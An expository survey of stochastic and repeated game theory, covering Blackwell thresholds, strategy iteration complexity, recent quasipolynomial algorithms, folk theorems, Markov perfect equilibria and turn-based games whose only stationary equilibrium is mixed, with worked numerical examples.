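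*Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games* calls the relevant cut-off for γ the Blackwell threshold. Above it, every strategy that is optimal in the discounted game remains optimal for all larger γ below 1. In the two-state game, the threshold is about 0.565. The paper also defines thresholds for a range of criteria between average-payoff optimality and Blackwell optimality, the strongest. An upper bound on the Blackwell threshold makes it possible to solve the average-payoff game by solving a single discounted game, and the amount of computation depends on how close the bound is to 1.

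In a game without chance moves, with n states and whole-number rewards between −W and W, a strategy that is optimal in the discounted game is also optimal for the average payoff if 1−γ is less than 1/(4n³W). Any pair of pure stationary strategies leads play along a path into a cycle, which then repeats. The average payoff is the sum of the rewards on the cycle divided by its length, so two different averages are at least 1/n² apart. For any such pair, (1−γ)V differs from the average by at most 2nW(1−γ), so a strategy that is optimal in the discounted game can fall short of the best average by at most 4nW(1−γ). When 1−γ is less than 1/(4n³W), this shortfall is smaller than 1/n² and must therefore be zero.

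For ten states and rewards up to 10, any discount factor γ above 0.999975 is close enough to one. The effective horizon needed here grows as a power of the number of states n, but it grows exponentially in the coin-tossing game.

### Improving a strategy step by step

Strategy iteration searches for an optimal strategy directly. Ronald Howard developed it for a single player in 1960, and others extended it to two. It starts with any pure stationary strategy for player 1 and repeats these steps:

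1. Find player 2's best response, which is a one-player problem, and compute the value V of every state under the resulting pair.
2. In each of player 1's states, compare the actions by their reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state.
3. Switch to the best action wherever it improves on the current one, and keep the current action if there is a tie.

The algorithm stops when no switch helps.

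For example, let γ = 0.9 and let the game have four states, A, B, C and D. Player 1 owns A and C, and player 2 owns B and D. In each state, the owner can end the game or pass to the next state, with D leading back to A. Player 2 loses whatever player 1 receives. Ending the game gives player 1 a reward of 4 in A, 6 in B, 3 in C and 8 in D. Passing gives player 1 nothing in A or C, 1 in B and 2 in D.

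| Player 1's strategy | Player 2's best response | A | B | C | D | Improvement for player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| end in A and C | pass in B and D | 4 | 3.70 | 3 | 5.60 | pass in C, worth 5.04 |
| end in A, pass in C | pass in B and D | 4 | 5.54 | 5.04 | 5.60 | pass in A, worth 4.98 |
| pass in A and C | end in B, pass in D | 5.40 | 6 | 6.17 | 6.86 | none |

The values never fall from one row to the next, because player 2 was already using a best response, and changing it cannot cancel player 1's gain from switching. Every switch raises at least one value, so no strategy can repeat, and since there are finitely many strategies, the process must end. In the last row, neither player can gain from a single deviation, so the pair of strategies is optimal.

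Hansen and colleagues proved that with n states and m actions in total, the algorithm stops after at most

(m+1)(1 + log_(1/γ)(n²/(1−γ)))

iterations. A slightly simplified version of their argument starts from the shortfall of a strategy, which is the gap between V* and the values the strategy secures. Each iteration improves the values at least as much as one of Shapley's updates, so the largest shortfall shrinks by a factor of γ or more.

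Let d be the largest one-step loss, measured against the optimal values, from any action in player 1's current strategy. Losing at most d in every round gives a total shortfall of at most d/(1−γ), and after j more iterations the shortfall is at most γ^j d/(1−γ). But any strategy that still uses the worst action falls short by at least d in that action's state. Once γ^j is below 1−γ, which takes 22 iterations at γ = 0.9, the shortfall is less than d, so no later strategy can use that action. Each such stretch of iterations permanently eliminates another action, and there are only m actions.

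The effective horizon affects the bound in two ways. It appears inside the logarithm because small losses can add up over 1/(1−γ) rounds. It also determines the base of the logarithm, because each iteration is only guaranteed to multiply the shortfall by at most γ. The second effect is much larger. The n² in the published bound comes from adding up the shortfalls of all states. With 100 states and five actions in each, the bound is about 55,000 iterations at γ = 0.9 and 690,000 at γ = 0.99. The four-state example needed only three iterations, although the bound for it is more than 400.

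The bound doesn't depend on the size of the rewards or the precision of the probabilities, so for any fixed γ, strategy iteration became the first strongly polynomial algorithm for these games. This means its number of arithmetic steps is at most a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. It isn't polynomial when γ is part of the input. Oliver Friedmann constructed games on which it takes exponentially many steps. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) cites a similar 2026 result for Howard's algorithm with only one player and no chance moves.

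Such games seem to be rare in practice, where strategy iteration usually works very well. Asadi and colleagues offer an explanation for games without chance moves. Even if an adversary chooses the game, changing every reward by a small random amount lets a version of strategy iteration that restarts with discount factors progressively closer to 1 run in polynomial time on average. This explanation doesn't extend to games with chance moves, because a 2023 result shows that strategy iteration can still be slow there after random changes, even with one player.

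### What changed in 2026

In October 2025, Hansen and Nie still described the exact complexity of simple stochastic games as an elusive open problem. The best algorithms whose running time depended only on the size of the game took subexponential time, which grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial. In July 2026, *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* sharpened the analysis of one of these algorithms.

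In October 2026, Soleymani and Farina found a quasipolynomial algorithm. For a game with n states and a permitted error ε, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it takes at most

(log(1/((1−γ)ε)))^(C log² n)

steps, where C is a constant. The effective horizon enters only through its logarithm, so raising it from a thousand to a million roughly doubles that part of the expression. The exponent still grows with n, so the time isn't polynomial, but it grows much more slowly than earlier bounds.

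The algorithm treats the unknown values V* as a point in a cube with one dimension per state. For each state, it determines which end of the current range it can safely cut, and removes an eighth of the range from that end. Making the cube a thousand times narrower takes 52 such cuts, whatever γ is. To choose the right end, which is the hard part, the algorithm splits the states into two halves, fixes the values of one half at the centre of the cube and solves the smaller problem for the other. This is reliable only when a value lies extremely close to one end, so the algorithm repeats it for many cubes and takes a majority vote. In a simple stochastic game, a sufficiently accurate approximation of V* determines the exact solution.

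OpenAI independently reached quasipolynomial time. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on October 6, 2026. An internal OpenAI model produced them, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists quasipolynomial algorithms for average-payoff and stochastic games among the results. According to Soleymani and Farina, OpenAI's algorithms rely on the fact that higher guesses never lead to lower updates in a zero-sum game. Their own algorithm doesn't need this property and also approximates the values of Shapley's games with simultaneous moves.

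In October 2026, it was still unknown whether polynomial-time algorithms exist for discounted turn-based games with γ in the input or for average-payoff games without chance. The one-player problem is easier because it can be written as a linear program, whereas nobody knows a compact linear program for two players. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* discusses OpenAI's November 2026 proof that linear programs can be solved in strongly polynomial time. The one-player discounted problem therefore has a strongly polynomial algorithm, even when γ is part of the input.

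### General-sum games at the limit

In general-sum games, a stationary equilibrium may no longer exist under the average payoff, which also affects the difficulty of the computation. Suppose two players take turns, and each can stop the game or pass. If player 1 stops, the players receive 1 and 0 respectively in that round and every later one. If player 2 stops, they receive 2 and 1 instead. As long as both pass, they receive 0 and 2 in each round.

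If player 1 never stops, player 2 does best never to stop either, but then player 1 would rather stop. If player 1 stops with any positive probability, player 2 does best to stop immediately and get 1, since waiting risks getting 0. But if player 2 always stops immediately, player 1 does better to pass and get 2. So no pair of stationary strategies, pure or mixed, is an equilibrium both when the game starts on player 1's turn and when it starts on player 2's.

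With discounting, Fink's theorem guarantees a stationary equilibrium. In this game, for γ above 1/2, each player stops with probability

(1−γ²)/(γ(2−γ)),

which is about 0.19 at γ = 0.9, 0.02 at γ = 0.99 and 0.002 at γ = 0.999. The probabilities tend to zero, so in the limit nobody ever stops. But for every γ below 1, someone stops after about half the effective horizon on average, and player 1's discounted payoff on their own turn, multiplied by 1−γ, is exactly 1. Under the limiting strategies, player 1's average payoff is 0.

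Vrieze gives a condition that rules out such a jump. If each pair of stationary strategies eventually leads play into a single group of states, the same one from every starting state, then limits of discounted stationary equilibria are equilibria for the average payoff. The stopping game violates this condition, because play can end up with either player's payoffs.

Frank Thuijsman and T. E. S. Raghavan proved in 1997 that general-sum turn-based games with average payoffs always have pure equilibria if strategies may depend on the history. For two players, let v_i(s) be the highest average payoff that player i can guarantee from state s when the other player tries only to minimize it. This is the value of a zero-sum turn-based game, so both players have pure stationary optimal strategies for it. In the equilibrium, each player follows the strategy that guarantees their own v_i. If one of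 them deviates, the other sees it immediately and switches permanently to minimizing the deviator's payoff. Since the reward in a single round doesn't affect the average, a player who deviates in state s can get at most the expected v_i of the next state. This is never more than v_i(s), while not deviating yields at least v_i(s).

In the stopping game, both players plan to stop. If player 1 passes, hoping player 2 will stop, player 2 keeps passing until player 1 stops. So player 2's move depends on history, because player 2 stops if the game starts on their turn but passes if player 1 has just passed. The threat to keep passing is also empty, since once player 1 has passed, player 2 could get 1 by stopping but will get 0 by passing if player 1 stops next. These strategies are an equilibrium from either starting state, but they aren't Markov perfect.

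## 1995 to 2013: patience, memory and the case for Markov strategies

In games with average payoffs, two players can support an equilibrium by remembering who deviated and punishing that player permanently. Discounted games allow such threats too, but only if there is no last round. In an episodic turn-based game in which no player is ever indifferent, backward induction gives exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium. That equilibrium is Markov, so players gain nothing by remembering more than the state and the round. In an infinite-horizon game, strategies that depend on the past can support outcomes that no pair of Markov strategies can.

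### A threat that needs an endless future

Suppose two players take turns choosing whether to cooperate or defect. As in Maskin and Tirole's duopolies, each choice stays in force for two rounds. In every round, a player's payoff depends on both choices in force:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 4 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting always gives a higher payoff in the current round, but both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose both start by cooperating, and each plans to keep cooperating until someone defects, and then to defect at every turn.

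A player who keeps cooperating gets 2/(1−γ). Defecting yields 4 while the other player is still committed to cooperating, and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore a best response if 2/(1−γ) ≥ 4, that is, if γ ≥ 1/2. The threat is credible because a player who expects the other to defect at every turn would only lose by cooperating. No harsher threat exists, since a player who always defects never gets less than 0 in a round, so no strategies can sustain permanent cooperation when γ is below 1/2.

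If a lone defector gets t, mutual cooperation pays c and mutual defection pays d, the condition becomes

γ ≥ (t − c)/(t − d).

It is the same when the players move simultaneously, because a defector then also has exactly one round before the other can react.

In a game of H rounds, the player who moves in round H defects, whatever has happened before. The player who moves in round H−1 knows this and defects as well, because cooperating would lower that player's payoff in round H−1, and by another 1 in round H, without changing the other's choice. The same reasoning applies back to the first round. The threat therefore doesn't deter the first player to move, who knows the other will defect anyway and so defects at once, even if γ is close to 1 and H is a million.

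Players can make threats in a finite game if it has several equilibria, because they can choose between them based on earlier behaviour. Marlats (2015), in *A Folk theorem for stochastic games with finite horizon*, gives a condition for long finite games. Their equilibrium payoffs must include, in the limit, one pair that is the same from every state and, for each player, another pair that is worse for that player. The finite prisoner's dilemma does not meet this condition because it has only one equilibrium.

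### What patient players can sustain

Patient players can sustain many outcomes besides permanent cooperation in the endless game. Results of this kind are called folk theorems, and they use payoffs multiplied by 1−γ. A payoff pair is feasible if it is a weighted average of the pairs in the one-round table. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the other player can force on them when they respond as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is 0 for both players.

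Yoon (2001), in *A Folk Theorem for Asynchronously Repeated Games*, proves that every feasible payoff pair above the minimax values is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium if γ is close enough to 1. The theorem has two main conditions:

- Every player gets a chance to move within some fixed number of rounds. With strict alternation, two rounds are enough.
- No two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning that one player's payoff is never just a rescaled version of the other's, with the same ranking of outcomes.

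The prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions. If player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates half the time, player 1 averages 3 and player 2 averages 0.5. Even this unequal outcome is an equilibrium outcome for patient players, because player 2 could expect only 0 after deviating.

In Yoon's proof, players need a reason to carry out punishments that may lower their own payoffs. After a deviation, the other players hold the deviator to the minimax value long enough to wipe out the gain. Play then moves to a phase that is worse for the deviator than the phases that follow other players' deviations. A player who fails to punish is punished next, and so ends up in a worse phase.

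Because of inertia, a deviator may be able to move again before everyone has switched to the punishing actions, a difficulty that doesn't arise with simultaneous moves. Yoon therefore lengthens the punishment with each further deviation during the switch. The proof assumes that players can observe the probabilities others use when they randomize and can coordinate on a public random signal.

Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, had already proved a folk theorem for a much wider class of games, in which actions can change the state. The theorem applies as γ approaches 1 and requires three conditions. The set of feasible long-run payoffs and each player's long-run minimax value must not depend on the starting state, and the feasible payoffs must have full dimension, which for two players means that they don't all lie on a line.

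The first two conditions exclude games in which one move can permanently change the future. In the partners' game, a sale ends any chance of earning 0.3 per round. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009) point out in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* that any one-shot game can be the first round of a stochastic game that then enters a permanent final state. Patience cannot help in such a game because the players have no later choices to make. Their theorem, which also covers players who see only noisy signals of each other's actions, requires that no player acting alone can prevent the game from reaching any of its states.

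Games like the alternating-move prisoner's dilemma fail this stricter requirement. The state includes the other player's last action, and player 1 can keep the game out of the state "player 1 has just defected" by never defecting. Dutta's conditions still hold, because each action lasts only two rounds and has almost no effect on a long-run average.

These theorems keep the transition probabilities fixed while γ rises, which describes players who become more patient but not necessarily players who move more often. If rounds get shorter, a state that changes about once a year is less likely to change in any given round. *Equilibrium Payoffs in Stochastic Games with Gradual State Changes* studies the limit as rounds get shorter, in which the starting state can still matter.

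### When the best outcome is the only one

The requirement that payoffs are not equivalent is essential. *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 1996; journal version 1997) studies players with identical payoffs. Suppose two players choose between standards A and B, again taking turns, with each choice in force for two rounds. In every round, both get 3 if both use A, 1 if both use B, and 0 if their choices differ.

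First suppose that both are using A. Let m be the lowest value that any subgame-perfect equilibrium gives in this situation, whichever player is about to move and whatever happened earlier (strictly, the greatest lower bound). The player on the move can keep A. That pays 3 now, and in the next round both are still using A with the other player on the move, which is worth at least m. So

m ≥ 3 + γm, and therefore m ≥ 3/(1−γ).

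No value can exceed 3/(1−γ), so for every γ, once both players use A, they stay with it forever. The argument depends on identical payoffs, because m bounds both players' values even though only one of them is choosing. With different payoffs, a player who keeps A would have to worry that the other might gain by leaving it.

Next suppose the other player is using A and the player whose turn it is has been using B. Switching to A gives 3/(1−γ), the highest possible value, so the player switches.

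Finally, suppose that both are using B. A player who switches to A gets 0 in this round, but the other will then follow, so the switch is worth 3γ/(1−γ). Staying with B forever is worth 1/(1−γ), which is less if γ is above 1/3. Waiting for the other to switch first is also worse, because it yields 1 now but loses 3γ by delaying the stream of 3s by a round. So for every γ above 1/3, the players reach A within two rounds of any starting point, and no threat can prevent it, because a player who punished the other by leaving A would suffer the same loss.

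With simultaneous moves, both players can use B forever, whatever γ is. A player who tries A gets 0 because the other has already chosen B for that round. The player who tried A chooses again in the next round, so the other has no reason to expect A and can keep using B. Taking turns removes this problem because the other player sees A before moving and knows it will stay in place for another round.

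Lagunoff and Matsui extend the result to any number of players and to random timing, provided that only one player can move at a time. Pan (2024), in *On the Equivalence of Synchronous Coordination Game and Asynchronous Coordination Design*, shows that sequential moves aren't always needed. In certain finite coordination games, players can irrevocably commit to the better action over several stages. Simultaneous commitments then guarantee as good an outcome as the best order of moves, at least if players never commit less when others commit more.

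### How fragile the result is

Suppose player 2 gets 1.1 instead of 1 when both use B. The players still agree that A is best, but their payoffs are no longer equivalent, so Yoon's folk theorem applies. For γ close enough to 1, threats can then sustain an equilibrium in which the players spend half their time on each standard and average only about 2 each.

More patience therefore doesn't always help. Lagunoff and Matsui derive a range of intermediate discount factors, about 0.37 to 0.48 in this example, for which A is the only outcome even when payoffs differ somewhat. Below 1/3, players who start with B can stay there because they would lose too much by switching. Near 1, they can settle for worse outcomes because they give future punishments so much weight. The range comes from a sufficient condition, so A may also be the only outcome for somewhat higher values of γ.

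Yoon (2003), in *The effective minimax value of asynchronously repeated games*, brings the two results together. The ordinary minimax value is calculated as if only the punished player can respond. The effective minimax value also lets any player with equivalent payoffs respond, and it takes account of who can move when. In the original coordination game with pure actions, it is 1 if the players move simultaneously, because neither can raise the common payoff alone when both use B. It is 3 if they take turns, so no equilibrium can give them less. When no two players have equivalent payoffs, the upper version of this value used in the folk theorem equals the ordinary minimax value, whatever the order of moves. Wen (2002), in *Repeated Games with Asynchronous Moves*, uses a similar idea to prove a folk theorem in which the bound depends on the order of moves.

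### Finding an equilibrium built on threats

Threats can also make an equilibrium easier to compute, because finding one only requires knowing how badly the other players can punish each deviator. Velner (2012) studies this for long-run average payoffs in *The Complexity of Infinitely Repeated Alternating Move Games*. For two players, even in zero-sum games, finding an exact equilibrium is as hard as solving an average-payoff game without chance, up to polynomial factors, and neither problem has a known polynomial-time algorithm.

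Approximate equilibria are easier to compute. Aaron Roth, Maria-Florina Balcan, Adam Kalai and Yishay Mansour had found an algorithm that computes an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table and in 1/ε. Velner extended it to find a pure ε-equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the highest that any ε-equilibrium achieves. With three or more players, these results make alternating-move games easier than simultaneous-move games, for which such an algorithm is unlikely to exist. With two players, simultaneous-move games are easier, because a polynomial-time algorithm finds their exact equilibria.

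### What Markov strategies rule out

A folk theorem predicts very little, because almost any reasonable payoff can occur. Economists often avoid this problem by considering only Markov strategies, as Maskin and Tirole did for their duopolies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the state is the other player's current choice and whose turn it is. A Markov strategy therefore cannot punish a player who defected long ago but is cooperating now.

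This restriction eliminates all cooperation. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating lowers a player's current-round payoff by 2 if the other player is cooperating and by 1 if the other is defecting. Any later reward for cooperating is the same in both cases, because the other player will choose again before the reward arrives. So a player who is willing to cooperate when the other is cooperating strictly prefers cooperating to defecting when the other is defecting.

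In equilibrium, then, neither player is more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Cooperating brings no reward, so both players always defect. For every γ, this is the only Markov perfect equilibrium, even if strategies can depend on the round number. With γ = 0.9, permanent cooperation is worth 20 to each player, but in the Markov perfect equilibrium the first player to move gets 4 and the other loses 1.

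The result changes if a lone cooperator loses 3 instead of 1. A player then gives up more by cooperating against a defector than against a cooperator. For γ between 0.5 and 0.6, the players can sustain cooperation by copying each other's last choice. For higher γ, copying fails because a player would rather end a spell of mutual defection by cooperating first. An equilibrium with permanent cooperation still exists, but after a defection the other player has to return to cooperation at random, with a probability of about 0.37 at each turn when γ = 0.9. So the Markov restriction doesn't rule out cooperation in general, but whether cooperation survives can depend on a payoff that the players never receive while they cooperate.

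### Deciding what counts as the state

Applying the restriction requires deciding which parts of the past belong to the state. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, derive this from the payoffs. They group histories so that, if the other players' strategies depend only on the group, each player ranks all plans for the future the same way after every history in that group. They choose the coarsest such grouping. A Markov strategy may depend only on the group.

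Suppose a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator loses 1, with the other payoffs as before. Cooperating then always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. The other player's current choice therefore shifts a player's payoff by a fixed amount, without changing how that player ranks plans. Under Maskin and Tirole's definition, that choice isn't part of the state, so a Markov strategy cannot react to it, and the players always defect.

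Maskin and Tirole had already argued in their duopoly papers that Markov strategies are simple. They add that restricting players to these strategies is practical, because it makes the effect of each state variable visible and leaves fewer parameters to estimate from data. They also argue that players should act the same way in situations that offer the same choices and prospects, and that minor causes should have only minor effects.

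This last principle addresses the problem, familiar from the duopoly papers, that the Markov restriction rules out nothing if every past action still affects payoffs slightly. Maskin and Tirole show that when payoffs change this slightly, a typical game still has an equilibrium close to each original Markov perfect equilibrium. They suggest concentrating on these equilibria, in which nearly irrelevant payoff differences have little effect on behaviour.

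Ariel Rubinstein objected that stationary strategies also require players to ignore experience. If a bargainer whose strategy is always to demand 50% has demanded 60% in each of the first 17 rounds, the other player must still expect a demand of 50% next. Maskin and Tirole reply that this describes a game in which players are unsure of each other's preferences. In such a game, a Markov strategy can depend on what players have learned from earlier behaviour. The reply works if the unexpected demands come from the bargainer's preferences, but it doesn't explain why a player who knows those preferences should ignore a long record of what the bargainer does.

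### Short memories and small shocks

Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, defend Markov strategies without appealing to their simplicity. They assume that only one player moves at a time and that all players, except perhaps one, can see only a limited number of rounds into the past. They also require an equilibrium to be the limit of equilibria in some sequence of games with smaller and smaller random payoff shocks, which each player observes privately. Only Markov equilibria meet these conditions.

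Their main example is a chain store that faces a new potential competitor in every period. If the competitor stays out, it gets 0 and the store gets 1. If it enters, the store can accommodate it, which gives the competitor 1 and the store 0, or fight, which gives each of them -1. (Bhaskar and colleagues allow other payoffs from fighting.) Each competitor sees only what happened in the previous period.

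With γ = 0.9, there is an equilibrium in which nobody enters. The store would fight an entrant half the time, so competitors are indifferent about entering. They stay out unless the store accommodated someone in the previous period, in which case they enter with probability 0.56, which makes the store indifferent between fighting and accommodating.

Small payoff shocks destroy this equilibrium. The next competitor won't know what happened before the current one arrived, so the store has no reason to let those events affect its response. An indifferent store could still let them affect it, but with shocks the store almost always strictly prefers one response. The current competitor therefore faces the same prospects whatever happened in the previous period, and because it too almost always has a strict preference, it ignores that period. Fighting no longer deters anyone, so every competitor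 enters and the store accommodates it.

The general proof extends this argument. A player has a reason to react to an irrelevant past event only if someone later will react to it too. If memory is limited, the last player who remembers the event has no reason to react, so the player before has none either, and so on back. *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games*, by Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, covers players who live forever and know the whole past, provided that their strategies look back only a limited number of rounds.

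The first prisoner's dilemma shows why the length of memory matters. Suppose γ = 0.9 and each player cooperates only if both choices now in force are cooperative. After a period of mutual defection, one player cooperates by mistake. The other is supposed to defect, which is worth 4, but cooperating would make both choices cooperative again and restore permanent cooperation, which is worth 20. The other player therefore cooperates, and anyone who expects this can end a punishment at any time by cooperating first. To keep the punishment going, the players must remember the original defection, however long ago it was. If they do, and γ is above 1/2, both players strictly prefer to follow the threat of permanent defection, so it survives small shocks.

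How convincing the result is depends mostly on whether memory is limited. Bhaskar and colleagues argue that a firm's managers or owners change over time, and new ones may not know the distant past. Owners could tell their successors about it, but an owner who is selling has a reason to report whichever history makes the firm look most valuable. The argument is less persuasive when the same two players stay in the game and keep reliable records.

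The other assumptions matter too. If players move simultaneously, two of them can react to the same past event because each expects the other to, and equilibria of this kind can survive shocks. Less precise information about past actions can also let players sustain cooperation. In one example, each player can pay 1 to give the previous player 2, and sees only the total number of gifts in the last two periods. Giving only after a total of two is an equilibrium that survives shocks, because a total of one doesn't reveal who failed to give.

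The argument supports the Markov restriction for duopolies in which firms choose quantities or capacities. It doesn't directly cover duopolies that sell identical goods and choose from a continuous range of prices, because random changes in cost don't affect a firm that has been undercut and sells nothing. Equilibria in which players randomize can survive the shocks, including the cooperative Markov equilibria of some prisoner's dilemmas. Each player then appears to randomize to an outsider who can't see the shocks.

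A public record can take the place of memory. If every competitor could look up whether the chain store had ever accommodated anyone, the threat to fight would deter entry even with small shocks. Bhaskar and colleagues count such a record as part of the state, so this equilibrium is Markov in their sense. Maskin and Tirole's definition excludes the record because it does not affect payoffs, and under that definition every competitor enters in the only Markov equilibrium.

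## 2005: turn-based games whose only stationary equilibrium is random

In a zero-sum game where players take turns, neither player ever needs to randomize. In a general-sum game, a stationary equilibrium can require randomizing even when players take turns and see every move. In 2005, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman presented an example in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, a game with two states and two actions in each whose only stationary equilibrium is mixed. They call such games NoSDE games, short for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium".

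### Keeping or sending the turn

Player 1 owns state 1 and player 2 owns state 2. The owner of the current state either keeps the turn or sends it to the other player:

| Action | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Either player can earn 1 per round by keeping the turn. Player 1 would earn more if player 2 kept it, and player 2 earns 3 whenever player 1 passes the turn.

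Let γ = 3/4, so that a reward of 1 in every round is worth 4. There are four pairs of pure stationary strategies, and in each of them one player gains by switching. The values below are for the switching player at the start of their own turn:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Who gains by switching | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep | keep | player 1, to sending | 4 | 9 |
| send | keep | player 2, to sending | 4 | 5.14 |
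| send | send | player 1, to keeping | 0 | 4 |
| keep | send | player 2, to keeping | 0 | 4 |

Each switch leads to the next row, and the last switch leads back to the first. Player 2 wants to match player 1's choice, while player 1 wants to do the opposite of player 2.

If one player used a pure strategy, the other's only best response would also be pure. So in a stationary equilibrium both players must mix, and each must be indifferent between keeping and sending. Let p be the probability that player 1 sends and q the probability that player 2 sends.

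Player 1 can keep the turn forever, so state 1 is worth 4 to player 1. Sending pays nothing immediately, so it is worth 4 only if state 2 is worth 16/3 to player 1. In state 2, player 1 gets 3 + (3/4)(16/3) = 7 if player 2 keeps and (3/4) × 4 = 3 if player 2 sends. Hence

7(1−q) + 3q = 16/3, which gives q = 5/12.

For the same reason, state 2 is worth 4 to player 2 and state 1 is worth 16/3. In state 1, player 2 gets 3 + (3/4) × 4 = 6 if player 1 sends and (3/4)(16/3) = 4 if player 1 keeps. Hence

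6p + 4(1−p) = 16/3, which gives p = 2/3.

These are the probabilities that Zinkevich and colleagues report, and no others make both players indifferent.

A player who keeps the turn moves twice in a row, so this isn't an alternating-move game. Adding states in which the player to move has only one action converts it into an alternating-move game with ten states and a discount factor of about 0.909. The new game's only stationary equilibrium uses the same probabilities as the original's, so strict alternation doesn't remove the need to randomize.

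### What happens at other discount factors

If player 2 always keeps, sending is worth 3γ/(1−γ) to player 1 and keeping is worth 1/(1−γ), so player 1 sends when γ is above 1/3. If player 1 always sends, player 2 can keep the turn for 1/(1−γ), or send it back each time and collect 3 in every second round, which is worth 3γ/(1−γ²). Sending is better when γ is above 1/2. Repeating the indifference calculation for a general γ gives the probabilities above that point:

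| γ | Player 1 sends with probability | Player 2 sends with probability |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| between 1/3 and 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| above 1/2 | 1/(2γ) | (3γ−1)/(4γ) |
| for example 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The equilibrium is therefore pure when the players are impatient and mixed when they are patient. As γ rises past 1/2, the probability that player 2 sends jumps from 0 to about 1/4. At exactly γ = 1/2, player 2 is indifferent, and any probability from 0 to 1/4 gives an equilibrium.

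As γ approaches 1, both probabilities approach 1/2, so the players still randomize in the limit. If both send half the time, each averages 1 per round, and neither can raise that average by keeping more or less often. In the stopping game with average payoffs, by contrast, the probability of stopping went to zero, and the limiting strategies were not an equilibrium.

### The last seven rounds

If the game has a known last round, backward induction gives pure moves. The table shows what each action is worth to the player who takes it, again with γ = 3/4:

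| Rounds left | Player 1: keep | Player 1: send | Choice | Player 2: keep | Player 2: send | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | keep | 1.00 | 0.00 | keep |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.25 | send | 1.75 | 0.00 | keep |
| 3 | 2.69 | 3.94 | send | 2.31 | 2.81 | send |
| 4 | 3.95 | 1.27 | keep | 3.11 | 3.23 | send |
| 5 | 3.96 | 2.21 | keep | 3.43 | 2.43 | keep |
| 6 | 3.97 | 3.91 | keep | 3.57 | 1.82 | keep |
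| 7 | 3.98 | 5.18 | send | 3.68 | 1.36 | keep |

The choices with seven rounds left are the same as with two, and from there the pattern repeats every five rounds without settling. Each player's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two states for that player. With four rounds left, player 1 keeps and player 2 sends, so the next round is in state 1 whichever state play is in now. The two states then differ only in that round's reward. State 1 is worth 1 more than state 2 to player 1, and the two are worth the same to player 2. The players make the same moves with nine rounds left, so the differences in value are the same, and the same five pairs of choices follow.

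The first move therefore depends on the episode's length even when the end is far away. If play starts in state 1, player 1's first move is to keep when the episode lasts 1,000 rounds and to send when it lasts 1,002. In the zero-sum game with two states, by contrast, the number of rounds left mattered only near the end.

### Running the cycle forwards

Every endless turn-based game has a pure equilibrium if strategies may depend on the round number. Zinkevich and colleagues look for one that repeats. In a cyclic equilibrium, the players cycle through a finite list of k stationary strategy pairs, using one pair per round, and neither player can gain by deviating at any stage of the cycle, in any state. A stationary equilibrium is the case k = 1. Sayin's episodic equilibria are cyclic equilibria whose cycle length is fixed in advance.

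Computer scientists call the repeated updating of values "value iteration". It works backward from the end, so players who want to use its output have to reverse the order. In the example, this gives a cycle of five stages:

| Stage | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's value in state 1 | Player 2's value in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | send | keep | 6.10 | 4.28 |
| 2 | keep | keep | 5.19 | 4.37 |
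| 3 | keep | keep | 5.59 | 4.49 |
| 4 | keep | send | 6.12 | 4.66 |
| 5 | send | send | 6.82 | 4.71 |

This is an exact equilibrium of the endless game, and at every stage the prescribed action is better than the alternative by at least 0.06. Play soon settles into a cycle in which player 2 keeps the turn for three rounds and then sends it, and player 1 immediately sends it back. Over each five-round cycle, player 1 averages 1.8 per round and player 2 averages 1.2. Both players do better by following this shared clock than by randomizing in the mixed equilibrium, where their long-run averages are about 1.21 and 1.13 and each player's value at their own turn is only 4.

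They can do even better if they also remember deviations. Suppose player 1 always sends and player 2 always keeps, which is worth 9 and 6 from state 1. Without a threat, player 2 would want to send the turn back, so the players can agree that if player 2 ever does, they will switch to the five-stage cycle, starting at stage 2. Player 1 then keeps the turn for three rounds before sending it again, so deviating is worth only about 1.96 to player 2, compared with 4 for keeping. The threat is credible because the cycle is itself an equilibrium.

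In other games, value iteration may never return to exactly the same differences. But two sets of values must eventually be nearly equal, as in the earlier construction of periodic ε-equilibria, and the moves computed between them, in reverse order, form an approximate cyclic equilibrium. For NoSDE games, Zinkevich and colleagues prove that value iteration finds an exact cycle after finitely many updates from any initial guess, if it breaks ties in favour of the higher total payoff.

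They also prove that, with this rule, the values never converge to those of the stationary equilibrium, even if the values start there. At those values player 1 is indifferent, so the rule picks sending, which gives player 2 the higher payoff. That raises player 2's value in state 1 from 16/3 to 6, and the values begin to cycle.

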